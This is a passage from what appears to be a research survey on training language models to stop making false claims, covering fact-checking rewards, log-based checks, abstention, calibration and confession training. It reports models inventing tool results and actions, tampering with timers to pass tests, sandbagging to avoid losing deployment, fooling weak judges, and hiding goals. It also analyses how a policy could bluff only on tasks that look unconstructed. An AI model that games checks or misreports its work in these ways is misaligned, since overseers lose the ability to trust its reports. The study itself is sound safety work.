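The comparison with VeriScore is less conclusive than it looks in the table. The VeriScore reward in this experiment seems to have been the share of supported claims, with no relevance term. A similar reward had already lowered reply quality in the Llama experiments. The binary rule may do no better than the VeriScore reward with a relevance term.

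A check that looks only for contradictions will also usually pass a made-up journal article, because few documents say that an article doesn't exist. VeriScore would label the article unsupported. A policy could in principle learn to invent details too obscure for any document to contradict, but the biographies suggest that this one didn't. Their evaluation counted a claim as correct only if evidence supported it, and the number of claims that failed this test fell from about 21 per reply to 5.

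### Right answers with false reasoning

Besides web pages, a grader can use a worked solution as evidence, which a developer can supply when a problem has a known answer. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) supplied worked solutions for questions about images and for mathematics problems with diagrams.

In one example, a model has to count the horses in a photograph. It correctly answers four, but it misses a horse on the far left and invents one in the lower right corner, partly hidden by a fence. A grader given only the reference answer, "4", would give this response full marks.

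The researchers collected 30,000 replies with a right answer but flawed reasoning, and had two reward models judge them with different amounts of context. The table shows the share of replies that each model marked as wrong.

| Reward model | No reference | Final answer | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 46% | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 51% | 55% | 82% |

With only the final answer, the larger model did slightly better than the smaller one, but having the full solution helped far more than using a larger model.

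The 82% needs some caution because the test set favours grading with the full solution in view. It consists of replies that the reward model in training had rejected under that condition and that the larger model also rejected. It also contains no sound replies, so it gives no false-alarm rate, and a grader that rejected everything would score 100%. The figures for the final answer are more useful. A grader given only the final answer would have rewarded nearly half of the replies, and people who inspected 1,000 of them confirmed flaws in 95.8%.

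Such replies made up about 9% of the roughly 230,000 that the policy wrote in training. Replacing the full solution with the final answer lowered the trained model's average on eight benchmarks from 66.7 to 64.7. These benchmarks mainly measure whether answers are right, so the scores are only indirect evidence that the model stopped inventing facts.

This method requires a worked solution for every problem. Lu and colleagues had the 32-billion-parameter model write the solutions and kept only problems that it could solve, which leaves out the hardest ones. The method also doesn't help with open questions that have no reference solution.

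### Evidence that the policy collects

An agent that searches for its own sources can be graded against what it found. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to look up medical literature, list claims with citations and then answer a question. A small language model estimates the probability that each cited passage supports its claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, the faithfulness reward $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average of these probabilities. If any claim falls short, it is $-0.5$. The total reward is

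$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.5\, r_{\text{faith}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{concise}},$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a right answer, $r_{\text{valid}}$ rewards relevant searches and $r_{\text{concise}}$ penalises having many of them. Suppose the answer is right and the policy lists ten claims. If all ten score 0.9, the first two terms add up to 1.45. If one of them scores 0.4 instead, the policy loses all credit for the right answer and the two terms come to $-0.25$.

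| Version of the model | Accuracy | Claims without support from their citations |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Rewarded for the answer only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Full reward, without the gate on accuracy | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |

This is strong causal evidence, because the versions start from the same model and differ in their rewards. Rewarding only the answer nearly doubled the rate of unsupported claims, while the full reward cut it to far below the starting rate without lowering accuracy. A different model, GPT-5.5, measured the final rates, and physicians who checked a sample found the same pattern.

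The reward checks only that a claim agrees with its source, so a claim copied from a mistaken abstract passes. It also can't show directly that the source influenced the answer. To test this, the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 17 points for the fully trained model but only 5 for the model rewarded for answers, which had evidently been answering from memory and adding citations afterwards.

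Here the policy chooses both the evidence and the claims. It could cite a dozen passages per claim so that at least one might happen to fit, and the penalty on searches is meant to discourage this. Removing the penalty raised the rate of unsupported claims only from 4.7% to 5.8%, so the loophole was minor. The policy also could not add documents to the medical collections it searched. The same check would be weaker on the open web, where an agent could publish the page it cites. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trains web search agents with a related reward, the share of rubric criteria that a judge considers met, taking into account whether citations support them.

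### Claims about actions

If a model says "I ran the tests" and the complete trajectory log contains no test run, the claim is false. A grader can therefore treat a missing log entry as proof that the model did not take the action, provided that the model can act only through tools that the log records. A failed web search is weaker evidence, because a claim may still be true when the search finds no support for it.

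Such checks take little compute, because a program can search the log for the command and compare the reported result with the recorded one, without a web search or a large model. In the threshold analysis, the detection rate can approach 1 and the false-alarm rate 0, so even a small penalty gives honest replies a higher expected reward than false ones. It is harder to recognise every way a reply can claim an action.

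Few training runs seem to use checks of this kind, and those that do mostly measure something else. *ARCHER* (2026), which trains small models to use a calculator, rewards agreement between the policy's calculator calls and a real execution. When a problem needs the calculator, the tool reward is

$$0.2\,u_{\text{used}} + 0.2\,u_{\text{obs}} + 0.6\,u_{\text{cons}},$$

for making a call, having a result attached to each call, and having results that match what the calculator returns. A call with an invented result would lose the last term but still earn 0.4. When no calculator is needed, using one costs 0.2, a rule that would also discourage the pointless browser sums of GPT-5.1.

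Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, train agents that search a library of about 50,000 tools before using them. The agent must declare which tools it has, and a phase of its work gets no reward if it declares a tool that its searches didn't return. The judge of the final answer also sees the tool results, and the answer's reward is capped at zero if it attributes a claim to a tool without support in those results. This also cancels the planning reward, which is multiplied by the answer's reward. The main results measure task success, so they don't show how much these rules reduced false reports.

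*CoHARL* (2026) reports a pilot run with a weaker grader, in which an 8-billion-parameter policy was trained on a mixture of test results and a judge's scores. Within 10 training steps, the rate at which the policy falsely claimed completion rose from 31% to 78%. The pilot doesn't establish whether the judge caused the increase.

A more thorough check traces where a reported number came from. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses this check to test agents, not to train them. The check searches for each answer value in the output of commands the agent ran, the inputs it read and the text it typed. If the agent typed a value that no command produced, it probably invented or copied it. GPT-5.6 Sol's "verified" equation would be harder to catch, because the value would presumably appear in both the typed script and the script's output.

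These checks fail when the claimed act lies outside the log. o3 wrote that it had run code on a laptop "outside of ChatGPT", and no log of ChatGPT's tools could contain that run. A grader can still reject the claim if its instructions state that the model can act only through those tools. But that rule would be wrong for an agent that delegates work to other agents with separate logs, or that relies on tests a colleague ran. A grader that doesn't see the chain of thought also can't check claims about thinking, such as "I double-checked the derivation".

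### What the checks cost

Searching the web for every claim is slow. The original VeriScore software took about two minutes per reply, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. Their training used about 4,000 prompts with four replies each. Checking those 16,000 replies one after another would take about 22 days at the old speed and 22 hours at the new one. The checker still used 32 high-end graphics processors, as many as the training itself.

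Chen, Asai and colleagues saved computation by checking whole replies at once, which was two to four times as fast as VeriScore. They also downloaded up to ten web pages per prompt before training began. Fixing the evidence in advance also keeps the policy from publishing a page that supports its own claims. But a claim passes if none of those pages covers the point it makes, because nothing contradicts it.

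Other designs avoid the search or use a smaller judge. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces live retrieval with a checklist of facts prepared beforehand and a reward model for truthfulness. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) trains a smaller reward model to score how faithfully a search agent uses its sources. Both make frequent checks more practical, but a reward model without access to documents can miss false claims on subjects poorly covered in its training data.

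Errors in retrieval are harder to fix with more computation. In the human study by Song and colleagues, even the top search result settled a claim only about 36% of the time. If the reward treats undecided claims as false, a true statement about an obscure person gets the same label as a made-up one. On such subjects, the reward can teach a policy to say less, but not which claims are true. Li and Ng's sentence-level reward doesn't penalise undecided sentences, so it penalises neither true nor made-up statements about obscure subjects.

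## Rewarding models for admitting failure or doubt

A grader that checks facts needs evidence about each claim, and that evidence may not exist for obscure subjects. A developer can avoid having to find it by setting tasks where the honest reply is to admit failure or doubt, such as a question about a missing image, and rewarding the policy for doing so. In the threshold analysis, this raises $h$, the reward for admitting failure.

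### Tasks that nobody could complete

OpenAI used this method on GPT-5's reasoning model, called GPT-5 below. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. It chose three settings where earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive:

- Coding tasks with an obstacle that the agent couldn't remove, such as missing network or hardware access, or a job too large to finish.
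- Questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes. Earlier models invented results when a tool was unreliable.
- Requests with something important removed, such as a question about an image without the image. Earlier models made up an answer or claimed to have solved the task.

o3's MacBook claim resembles the first group, since the model had no hardware to run the code on.

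If the developer makes every call to the browser return an error, a reply that describes what the model found on a web page is false. A grader normally has to find out whether a claim is true, but here it needs only a note of what the developer disabled, not a trajectory log or a web search. With that note, it can catch nearly every false claim with few false alarms, as it could with a complete log.

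This certainty covers only the part of the task that the developer broke. If a coding agent has no network access, any claim that it ran tests over the network is false, but a claim that it ran local tests may be true. Similarly, a model with a disabled browser can still honestly give an answer it learned in pretraining, as long as it doesn't claim to have looked it up.

OpenAI tested the result on four sets of prompts. One was *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which contains 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't say what the dog weighs. *Recall* is the share of such questions on which the model abstains. Asking for clarification or pointing out what is missing counts as abstaining.

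The other three rows give the rate of deception, so lower is better. They include the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 results discussed earlier.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Browsing tool that returns only errors | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% or 89% |
| AbstentionBench recall (higher is better) | 44% | 53% | not listed | not listed |

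GPT-5 did much better than o3 on all three deception tests. The improvement with broken tools lasted through GPT-5.2, but some of the improvement on coding disappeared and most of the improvement on missing images did. (The two GPT-5.2 figures for missing images are for looser and stricter answer formats.)

The missing-image figures aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI counted responses it classified as deceptive for GPT-5 but measured whether the model attempted an answer for the later models. The change in measure can't explain the rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, because both results come from the same card. OpenAI describes its overall safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5. If that approach included training on the impossible tasks, it didn't reliably preserve this kind of honesty when other parts of the training changed.

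Results on these tests are harder to track after GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI's main deception estimates come from replayed ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses the same method and reports that some kinds of deception were more common than in GPT-5.4 and others less common. Ordinary conversations probably include few broken tools or missing images, so these averages can't show whether GPT-5's gains lasted.

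OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 on health questions and handled cases with missing information worse. A model that doesn't ask for missing information is more likely to guess, though this result doesn't measure deception.

### Three scores instead of two

A developer can't remove the answer from every question that a model might get wrong. For ordinary factual questions, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a reward with three values:

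$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains,} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

This is Kalai and colleagues' penalty for a 50% confidence target, except that the prompt doesn't mention it. The table compares the expected rewards with those under binary scoring.

| Chance of being right | Binary: answer | Binary: abstain | Three-valued: answer | Three-valued: abstain |
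|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | 0 | $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ | 0 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0 | $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ | 0 |

Under binary scoring, the policy does better to answer whether its confidence is 30% or 70%. Under three-valued scoring, it does better to abstain at 30% and answer at 70%.

GRPO compares attempts at the same question, so the policy doesn't have to estimate its own confidence for this to work. Suppose that out of eight attempts, two are right, four are wrong and two abstain. The mean reward is $-0.25$, so each abstention scores above average and gets an advantage of about $+0.30$. If four were right and two wrong, the mean would be $+0.25$ and an abstention's advantage would be about $-0.30$. In general, training encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group.

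Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents. They also varied $a$, the reward for abstaining.

| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued, $a = -0.5$ | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Three-valued, $a = 0$ | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
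| Three-valued, $a = 0.5$ | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

This is good causal evidence because the trained versions differ only in the reward. Binary scoring almost eliminated abstention. When abstentions were scored at zero instead, the rate of wrong answers halved and the rate of correct answers fell by 3.7 points.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of $a = 0$ for abstaining gives the best balance and that a positive one leads to too much abstention. But they rank the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same as the reward rule with $a = 0$. If the ranking gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with $a = 0.5$ would come first, by 51.6 to 49.2.

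The extra abstentions are also roughly what the higher reward should produce. Answering pays when $2p - 1 > a$, or

$$p > \frac{1+a}{2},$$

so raising $a$ from 0 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 50% to 75%. The model then abstained on 9.7% more of the questions and lost 6.1 points of right answers. About 63% of the added abstentions therefore replaced right answers, which is between the two thresholds. Whether that is too much depends on how costly a wrong answer is to the user.

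### Stating a probability

Abstention hides some information, since a model that is 45% sure and one that has no idea both say "I don't know". Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give an answer $y$ and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. (Here $q$ is the model's stated confidence, not the grader's detection rate.) With $y^*$ the reference answer, the reward is

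$$R = \mathbf{1}[y \equiv y^*] - \left(q - \mathbf{1}[y \equiv y^*]\right)^2.$$

The first term is the usual binary reward. The second is the Brier score, a standard penalty in forecasting for the gap between a stated probability and what happened. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, where it is $p^2$. That is 0.09 for an answer with a 30% chance of being right and 0.49 for one with a 70% chance. Claiming certainty would earn $-0.4$ and $0.4$ on these answers, the same as answering under the three-valued reward, and stating zero confidence would earn 0, the same as abstaining.

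Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the policy also has a reason to give the answer it considers most likely to be correct. Some other confidence penalties don't provide this incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer given with an honest 30% confidence would earn about $-0.31$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably bounded penalty avoids this problem.

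The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Version of the model | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: calibration error |
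|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from having the model analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the binary reward to do this analysis before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

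A stated probability lets the user decide when an answer is too doubtful to rely on. But computing the reward requires a reference answer, and the probability applies only to the model's answer, not to its other claims. A model could honestly report 70% confidence and still falsely say that it had checked the result in Python.

### Carrying honesty over to other obstacles

GPT-5 improved most over o3 on tests that closely match its training. Its deception rate was 64% lower on impossible coding tasks, 82% lower with broken tools and 90% lower with missing images. On AbstentionBench, the rate at which it failed to abstain on unanswerable questions was only 16% lower (47%, compared with 56% for o3).

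AbstentionBench includes questions with missing context, much like those in OpenAI's third training setting, but also questions with false premises, outdated facts or no agreed answer. OpenAI reports only overall recall, so the improvement could come entirely from the questions with missing context.

OpenAI also divided the coding tasks by type of obstacle and found less deception than in o3 for 10 of the 11 types. This would be strong evidence of carry-over if the training had left some of those types out, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did. A direct test would train a model on ten types and measure its honesty on the eleventh, but OpenAI's account of this training doesn't report one. GPT-5's lower rate of deception in real traffic is only weak evidence of carry-over.

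In the smaller experiments, the effects of training partly carried over to other kinds of question. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, but wrong answers also fell sharply on three other sets of factual questions. For the Llama model with retrieved documents, the average rate of wrong answers across all four sets fell from 54.1% to 18.8%. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, calibration also improved on unfamiliar tests, but the calibration error was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. Neither experiment tested whether a model that admits doubt about facts also admits that it didn't run a program.

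There is some reason to expect carry-over, because models often seem to detect the problem before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought but still gave definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. A reward for admissions may therefore only need to teach the model to report what it has already detected.

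Ordinary training can make models worse at admitting doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, a family of open models, and found that the models got worse at abstaining after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A developer who rewards models for admitting failure or doubt in one part of training may therefore lose some of the benefit in another.

### When a model abstains too much

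A model that abstained on every question would have perfect recall on AbstentionBench. The benchmark therefore also includes answerable questions and measures *precision*, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was generally high in the models they tested. OpenAI published only recall for GPT-5, and the company's deception results don't include how often GPT-5 gave up on tasks it could have done.

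SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, gives some reassurance. The table treats the rates as shares of all questions, as before.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

GPT-5 mini left about half the questions unanswered. Its share of correct answers was only 2 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, while its share of wrong answers was 49 points lower, so almost all of its additional abstentions seem to have replaced errors. GPT-5 abstained only slightly more often than o3, so the impossible tasks evidently didn't make it cautious about facts in general.

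A model that often abstains isn't necessarily too cautious. Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MuSiQue, a difficult question set, without giving it documents to consult. Before training, it answered 8% of the questions correctly and 77% wrongly. After training, it abstained on 91%, answered 4% correctly and got 5% wrong, so it lost half of its few right answers but avoided most of its errors.

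The same rate was far too high on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wei and colleagues used a method called R-Tuning to fine-tune a model to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all of 256 attempts. On GSM8K, this model abstained on 91% of the problems and got 2% right, while the original model got 83% right. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 3% and got 85% right.

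Part of the damage may have come from imitating short answers. A model fine-tuned on reference answers alone never abstained on GSM8K and got only 16% right, perhaps because it had stopped writing out its working. The R-Tuning model may have had the same problem and abstained on questions it could no longer solve.

Labels for what a model doesn't know also go out of date as it trains. Wei and colleagues gave $+1$ for abstaining on questions the model had failed before training. This did worse than the plain three-valued reward, and they attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed. Labels based on a missing image don't have this problem, because the image stays missing however capable the model becomes.

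### Recognising the constructed cases

The earlier example of a grader that catches false claims on only some prompts applies here too. A policy could learn to admit failure when a task looks deliberately broken and to bluff when it fails for ordinary reasons.

Suppose that a share $c$ of the tasks a policy fails in training are constructed ones, where an admission earns 1 and a false claim earns 0. On the rest, an admission earns 0 and a false claim earns 1 if the grader misses it, which happens half the time. A policy that can't tell the two kinds apart expects $c$ from always admitting failure and $0.5(1-c)$ from always making the false claim. Honesty pays when

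$$c > 0.5(1-c), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad c > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A policy that can tell the constructed tasks from ordinary ones gets the most reward by being honest only on the constructed tasks. Adding more of them doesn't change this, so the developer has to make them harder to distinguish from ordinary failures or improve the grader on the other tasks.

Models can probably recognise some constructed tasks more easily than others. A browser that returns an error on every call is unusual, whereas users do forget to attach images. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 can often tell standard tests from real conversations, but this doesn't show that it is less honest when it thinks a task is real.

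A health test of GPT-5.5 comes closer to showing a change in behaviour. The prompts included a patient's own diagnosis, and the model's chain of thought often mentioned that the diagnosis might be a trap. OpenAI found that the model didn't visibly cite the diagnosis as evidence, yet was more likely to choose it as the final answer. Suspicion of a trap accompanied a less faithful chain of thought here. The test didn't involve admitting failure, so it doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 is honest only about tasks that look constructed.

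## Rewarding an honest report separately from the answer

A policy that can recognise tasks built to test its honesty may admit failure only on those tasks. A developer could also ask for admissions after ordinary tasks, and make sure that admitting something never lowers the policy's reward. OpenAI tested this idea on a version of GPT-5 Thinking in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). The model answers as usual and then, on request, writes a second output that OpenAI calls a *confession*.

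### A second output with its own reward

The method has five steps.

1. The policy answers the prompt, and the usual graders score the answer.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, asks for a report on that answer.
3. The policy lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, and says whether it followed each one and why. It also lists uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
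4. A separate reward model, called the judge below, scores the report on whether the list is complete, the analysis accurate and the uncertainties covered.
5. Training applies this score only to the report. The answer keeps its own reward, whatever the policy admits.

The last step removes a reason to hide false claims. Suppose an answer containing a false claim has earned a reward of 1, an honest report earns another 1, and the judge accepts a denial as honest half the time. The policy then earns 2 in total if it admits the false claim and an average of 1.5 if it denies it. If the developer took back the answer's reward after each admission, admitting the claim would earn only 1, and the policy would earn more by denying it.

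For the same reason, a confession reveals a false claim but does not prevent it. The answer still gets the same reward for the false claim, and a user who reads only the answer still sees the claim. OpenAI presents the method as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis. Confessions could reduce false claims indirectly if developers used them to find and repair faulty graders.

In OpenAI's main example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its chain of thought, the model notes that exact counts are hard to ensure and that it should approximate. In its answer, it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as though it had counted. It then confesses that it failed this instruction and that the first sentence doesn't appear to have 12 words. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes another example, in which a coding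 agent passes its tests by manipulating a timer and later admits it. o3 similarly tampered with timing functions in METR's tests.

When o3 was questioned about its earlier answers, OpenAI had already discarded the reasoning behind them. A confession also avoids this problem. In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, four of the researchers point out that the policy can draw on all of its original reasoning while it confesses, including any it never put into words (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

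### What the 4.4% measures

OpenAI tested the trained model on datasets that differed from its training data and were meant to provoke hallucination, reward hacking, scheming and broken instructions. On average, 4.4% of the outcomes were false negatives, in which the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess. As OpenAI defines it, this is a share of all responses. The share of violations that the model failed to confess is larger:

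$$P(\text{no confession} \mid \text{violation}) = \frac{0.044}{P(\text{violation})}.$$

| Responses that break the instructions | Violations left unconfessed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 10% | 44% |

A model that never confessed would also score 4.4% if it broke its instructions in 4.4% of its responses. The true miss rate is probably towards the top of the table, since OpenAI chose tests that provoke violations and says the model is very likely to confess to them. But the figure can't be applied to ordinary conversations, where violations are rarer.

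GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before this training. Barak and colleagues compared its reports from before and after a newer, improved training run. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report this as a failed objective and less likely to say only that it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model hadn't misbehaved, because most of those reports were already correct.

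In one test, however, the model failed to confess fully more often after training than before. The test measured sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, by telling the model that a score above 50% would stop its deployment. In most of these cases, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it did so to avoid scoring above 50%. The researchers acknowledge that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why it did it.

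### Accurate reports under a weak judge

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weaker model as the judge of both the answers and the confessions. The task again set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The policy learned to mislead it with false counts in brackets, so the judge caught fewer and fewer wrong answers. The confessions improved over the same period, and by the end the policy confessed in nearly 100% of cases where it had missed the word counts.

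Barak and colleagues explain this by assuming that honesty is the "path of least resistance", meaning the easiest way to earn the confession reward. In their example, a policy facing a hard programming task has a 10% chance of writing code that passes the tests and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so fooling the grader is the better strategy for the answer. In the confession, a denial might still fool the judge half the time, but the policy can point to the exact line where it cheated. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward than a denial.

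The explanation relies on admissions being easier to check than answers. To assess an answer, the judge has to look for every possible fault, but to assess an admission, it only has to check for the fault the policy reported. Even a judge that counts badly may be able to confirm that a particular sentence is one word short.

The experiment did not include a control run with the same answer reward and no confession reward. A critic who had worked on similar methods at Anthropic thought the confessions might have improved anyway, because in his unpublished experiments, models that learned to exploit a coding task would still admit it. One of OpenAI's researchers expected no improvement without the confession reward. Without that control, it is unclear how much the confession reward contributed. The experiment does provide evidence that a policy can learn to deceive in its answers without also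 deceiving in its confessions.

### When the judge can't check the report either

A careful judge can verify the word counts from the text. A claim such as "I ran the tests" is harder to verify. Suppose the judge has no trajectory log. Then it accepts the report "I ran them" with probability $u$ and "I never ran them" with probability $v$, and neither probability depends on what the policy did.

If $u > v$, the policy gets the most reward by always reporting that it ran the tests. If $v > u$, it gets the most by always confessing, even when it did run them. Either way, the developer can't learn from the report whether the tests were run. If $u = v$, the policy keeps whatever habit it had before. That habit may well be honest, but the honesty then comes from earlier training, not the confession reward.

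OpenAI says that confession training works without *ground truth*, a definitive label of whether the model broke an instruction. This is consistent with the argument above, because a judge without such labels can still check a report against the answer. But the success with word counts may not extend to fabricated actions unless the judge also gets the log.

Readers of the follow-up raised a related objection about subtle cheating. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the cheating unaided, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it as inaccurate. A policy that confesses earns its reward 95% of the time, and one that lists a few trivial faults and omits the cheating earns it 99.9% of the time. A penalty $\lambda$ for being caught makes honesty pay only when

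$$0.999 - 0.001\lambda < 0.95, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \lambda > 49.$$

In their replies, Barak, Wu and colleagues say they are exploring judges that use more computation than the policy, along with heavy penalties for leaving out any tampering or judgement call. They also argue that a policy can rarely predict with certainty what the judge will miss, so confessing is safer. This argument seems right for blatant cheating, where the evidence is easy to show. It is less convincing when the policy can predict what a person would conclude from the visible evidence, because a report that "everything is fine" is then as hard to check as the answer itself.

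### Honesty or more careful checking

A model can learn to write better confessions without becoming more honest. The critic from Anthropic noted that OpenAI's tests encouraged bad behaviour in the answer but put no obvious pressure on the model to lie about it afterwards. If the model was already willing to admit its faults, training had little dishonesty to remove and may only have made the reports more thorough.

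OpenAI's researchers checked the model from before confession training and found no case where it had intentionally left something out. They agreed that the improvement might come from thoroughness, though they didn't rule out greater honesty. They had a good reply to one version of the criticism, that the model had merely learned what its training judge rewarded. The tests used a different judge, which checked whether the report mentioned the specific misbehaviour being tested for. But the training judge seemed to score longer confessions higher, and longer reports might mention more faults whether or not they occurred. On some tests, false confessions increased slightly.

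An independent replication suggests that a model's ability to check its own work matters a great deal. It used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and a similar word-count task. A weaker model scored the answers, and a word-counting program scored the confessions. Over 100 training steps, the confessions became more accurate even though the trained model met all the word counts in at most 10% of its answers.

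The replication also tested models that hadn't been trained to confess. When the prompt made them number every word before reporting, most of the incorrect confessions disappeared. Larger models more often counted without being told to. The models were evidently willing to report the failure but hadn't noticed it. This is weaker evidence about deliberate cheating, because the small model didn't come up with the false counts by itself. The prompt told it to write a count after each sentence, and it wrote the requested number.

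System prompts that mentioned a demanding reviewer or a penalty for failed answers didn't reduce honesty, but an explicit instruction to always claim full compliance cut honest confessions of failure to about 3%.

OpenAI likewise attributes almost all of its model's missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore better suited to lies and bluffs, where the model has some sign that its claim lacks support, than to errors it hasn't noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol's "verified" equation probably involved both an unsupported claim and an unnoticed error, so a confession could have revealed the missing verification but perhaps not the flaw in the script.

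The report is also limited to the questions that the developer asks. A policy may answer all of them honestly and never mention a problem that the developer didn't think to ask about. A chain of thought has no fixed list of topics, so it can reveal such problems by accident.

### Anthropic's tests on models that lie

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied models under actual pressure to lie, using five settings built on older Claude models. In one, a system prompt gives the model a role with a reason to lie, such as a campaign worker on the phone to a voter. In another, the researchers had trained the model to follow encrypted instructions and deny having any. They gave their methods no labelled examples from these settings, because a developer wouldn't have labels for claims that nobody can check.

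Their best training method used examples of honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception. In one example, the system prompt tells a car-repair assistant to play down serious faults, and the assistant tells a driver with grinding brakes that it is safe to drive. The user then asks whether this advice was honest, and the assistant admits it wasn't.

| Method | Average rate of honest responses |
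|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% |
| Honesty training | 52% |
| Honesty training and a prompt that asks for honesty | 65% |

Training on unrelated data such as code helped much less, so the improvement doesn't come merely from disrupting what the models had learned about lying. The results varied widely between settings, and honesty training reached only 36% for a model trained to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it.

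Wang and colleagues also tried something close to a confession channel, a specially marked mode in which the model learned to be completely honest. It did no better than teaching the model to be honest in general. The models still sometimes lied in the honest mode, even when the researchers tried to separate it from ordinary replies by giving it a distinctive style or by training the model to lie in ordinary replies. Training the model to be honest in the special mode also made its ordinary replies more honest.

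This weakens the case for a separate channel, since habits from the answer can carry over into the report. OpenAI's run with the weak judge supports a separate channel, because its policy kept confessing as its answers got more deceptive. The two studies differ in too many ways to resolve the disagreement. Anthropic's researchers had the model imitate written examples, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a newer model. A direct test would apply OpenAI's method to a model that already lies in its confessions.

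Anthropic's models were fairly good at recognising their own lies when asked about them in a new conversation. Given one honest response and one lie, they rated the lie as more likely to be false 82% of the time, and honesty training and prompting raised this to 88%. A developer could use these judgements to find false claims in stored conversations. The researchers didn't test the judgements as a training reward. A policy trained on that reward could learn to produce lies that the judging model misses.

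### Whether graders should see the chain of thought

A grader that reads the chain of thought can check a model's account of its own thinking and see a plan to invent links before the links appear. But penalising a model for what it writes in that reasoning can lead it to leave that content out, and it may still make false claims.

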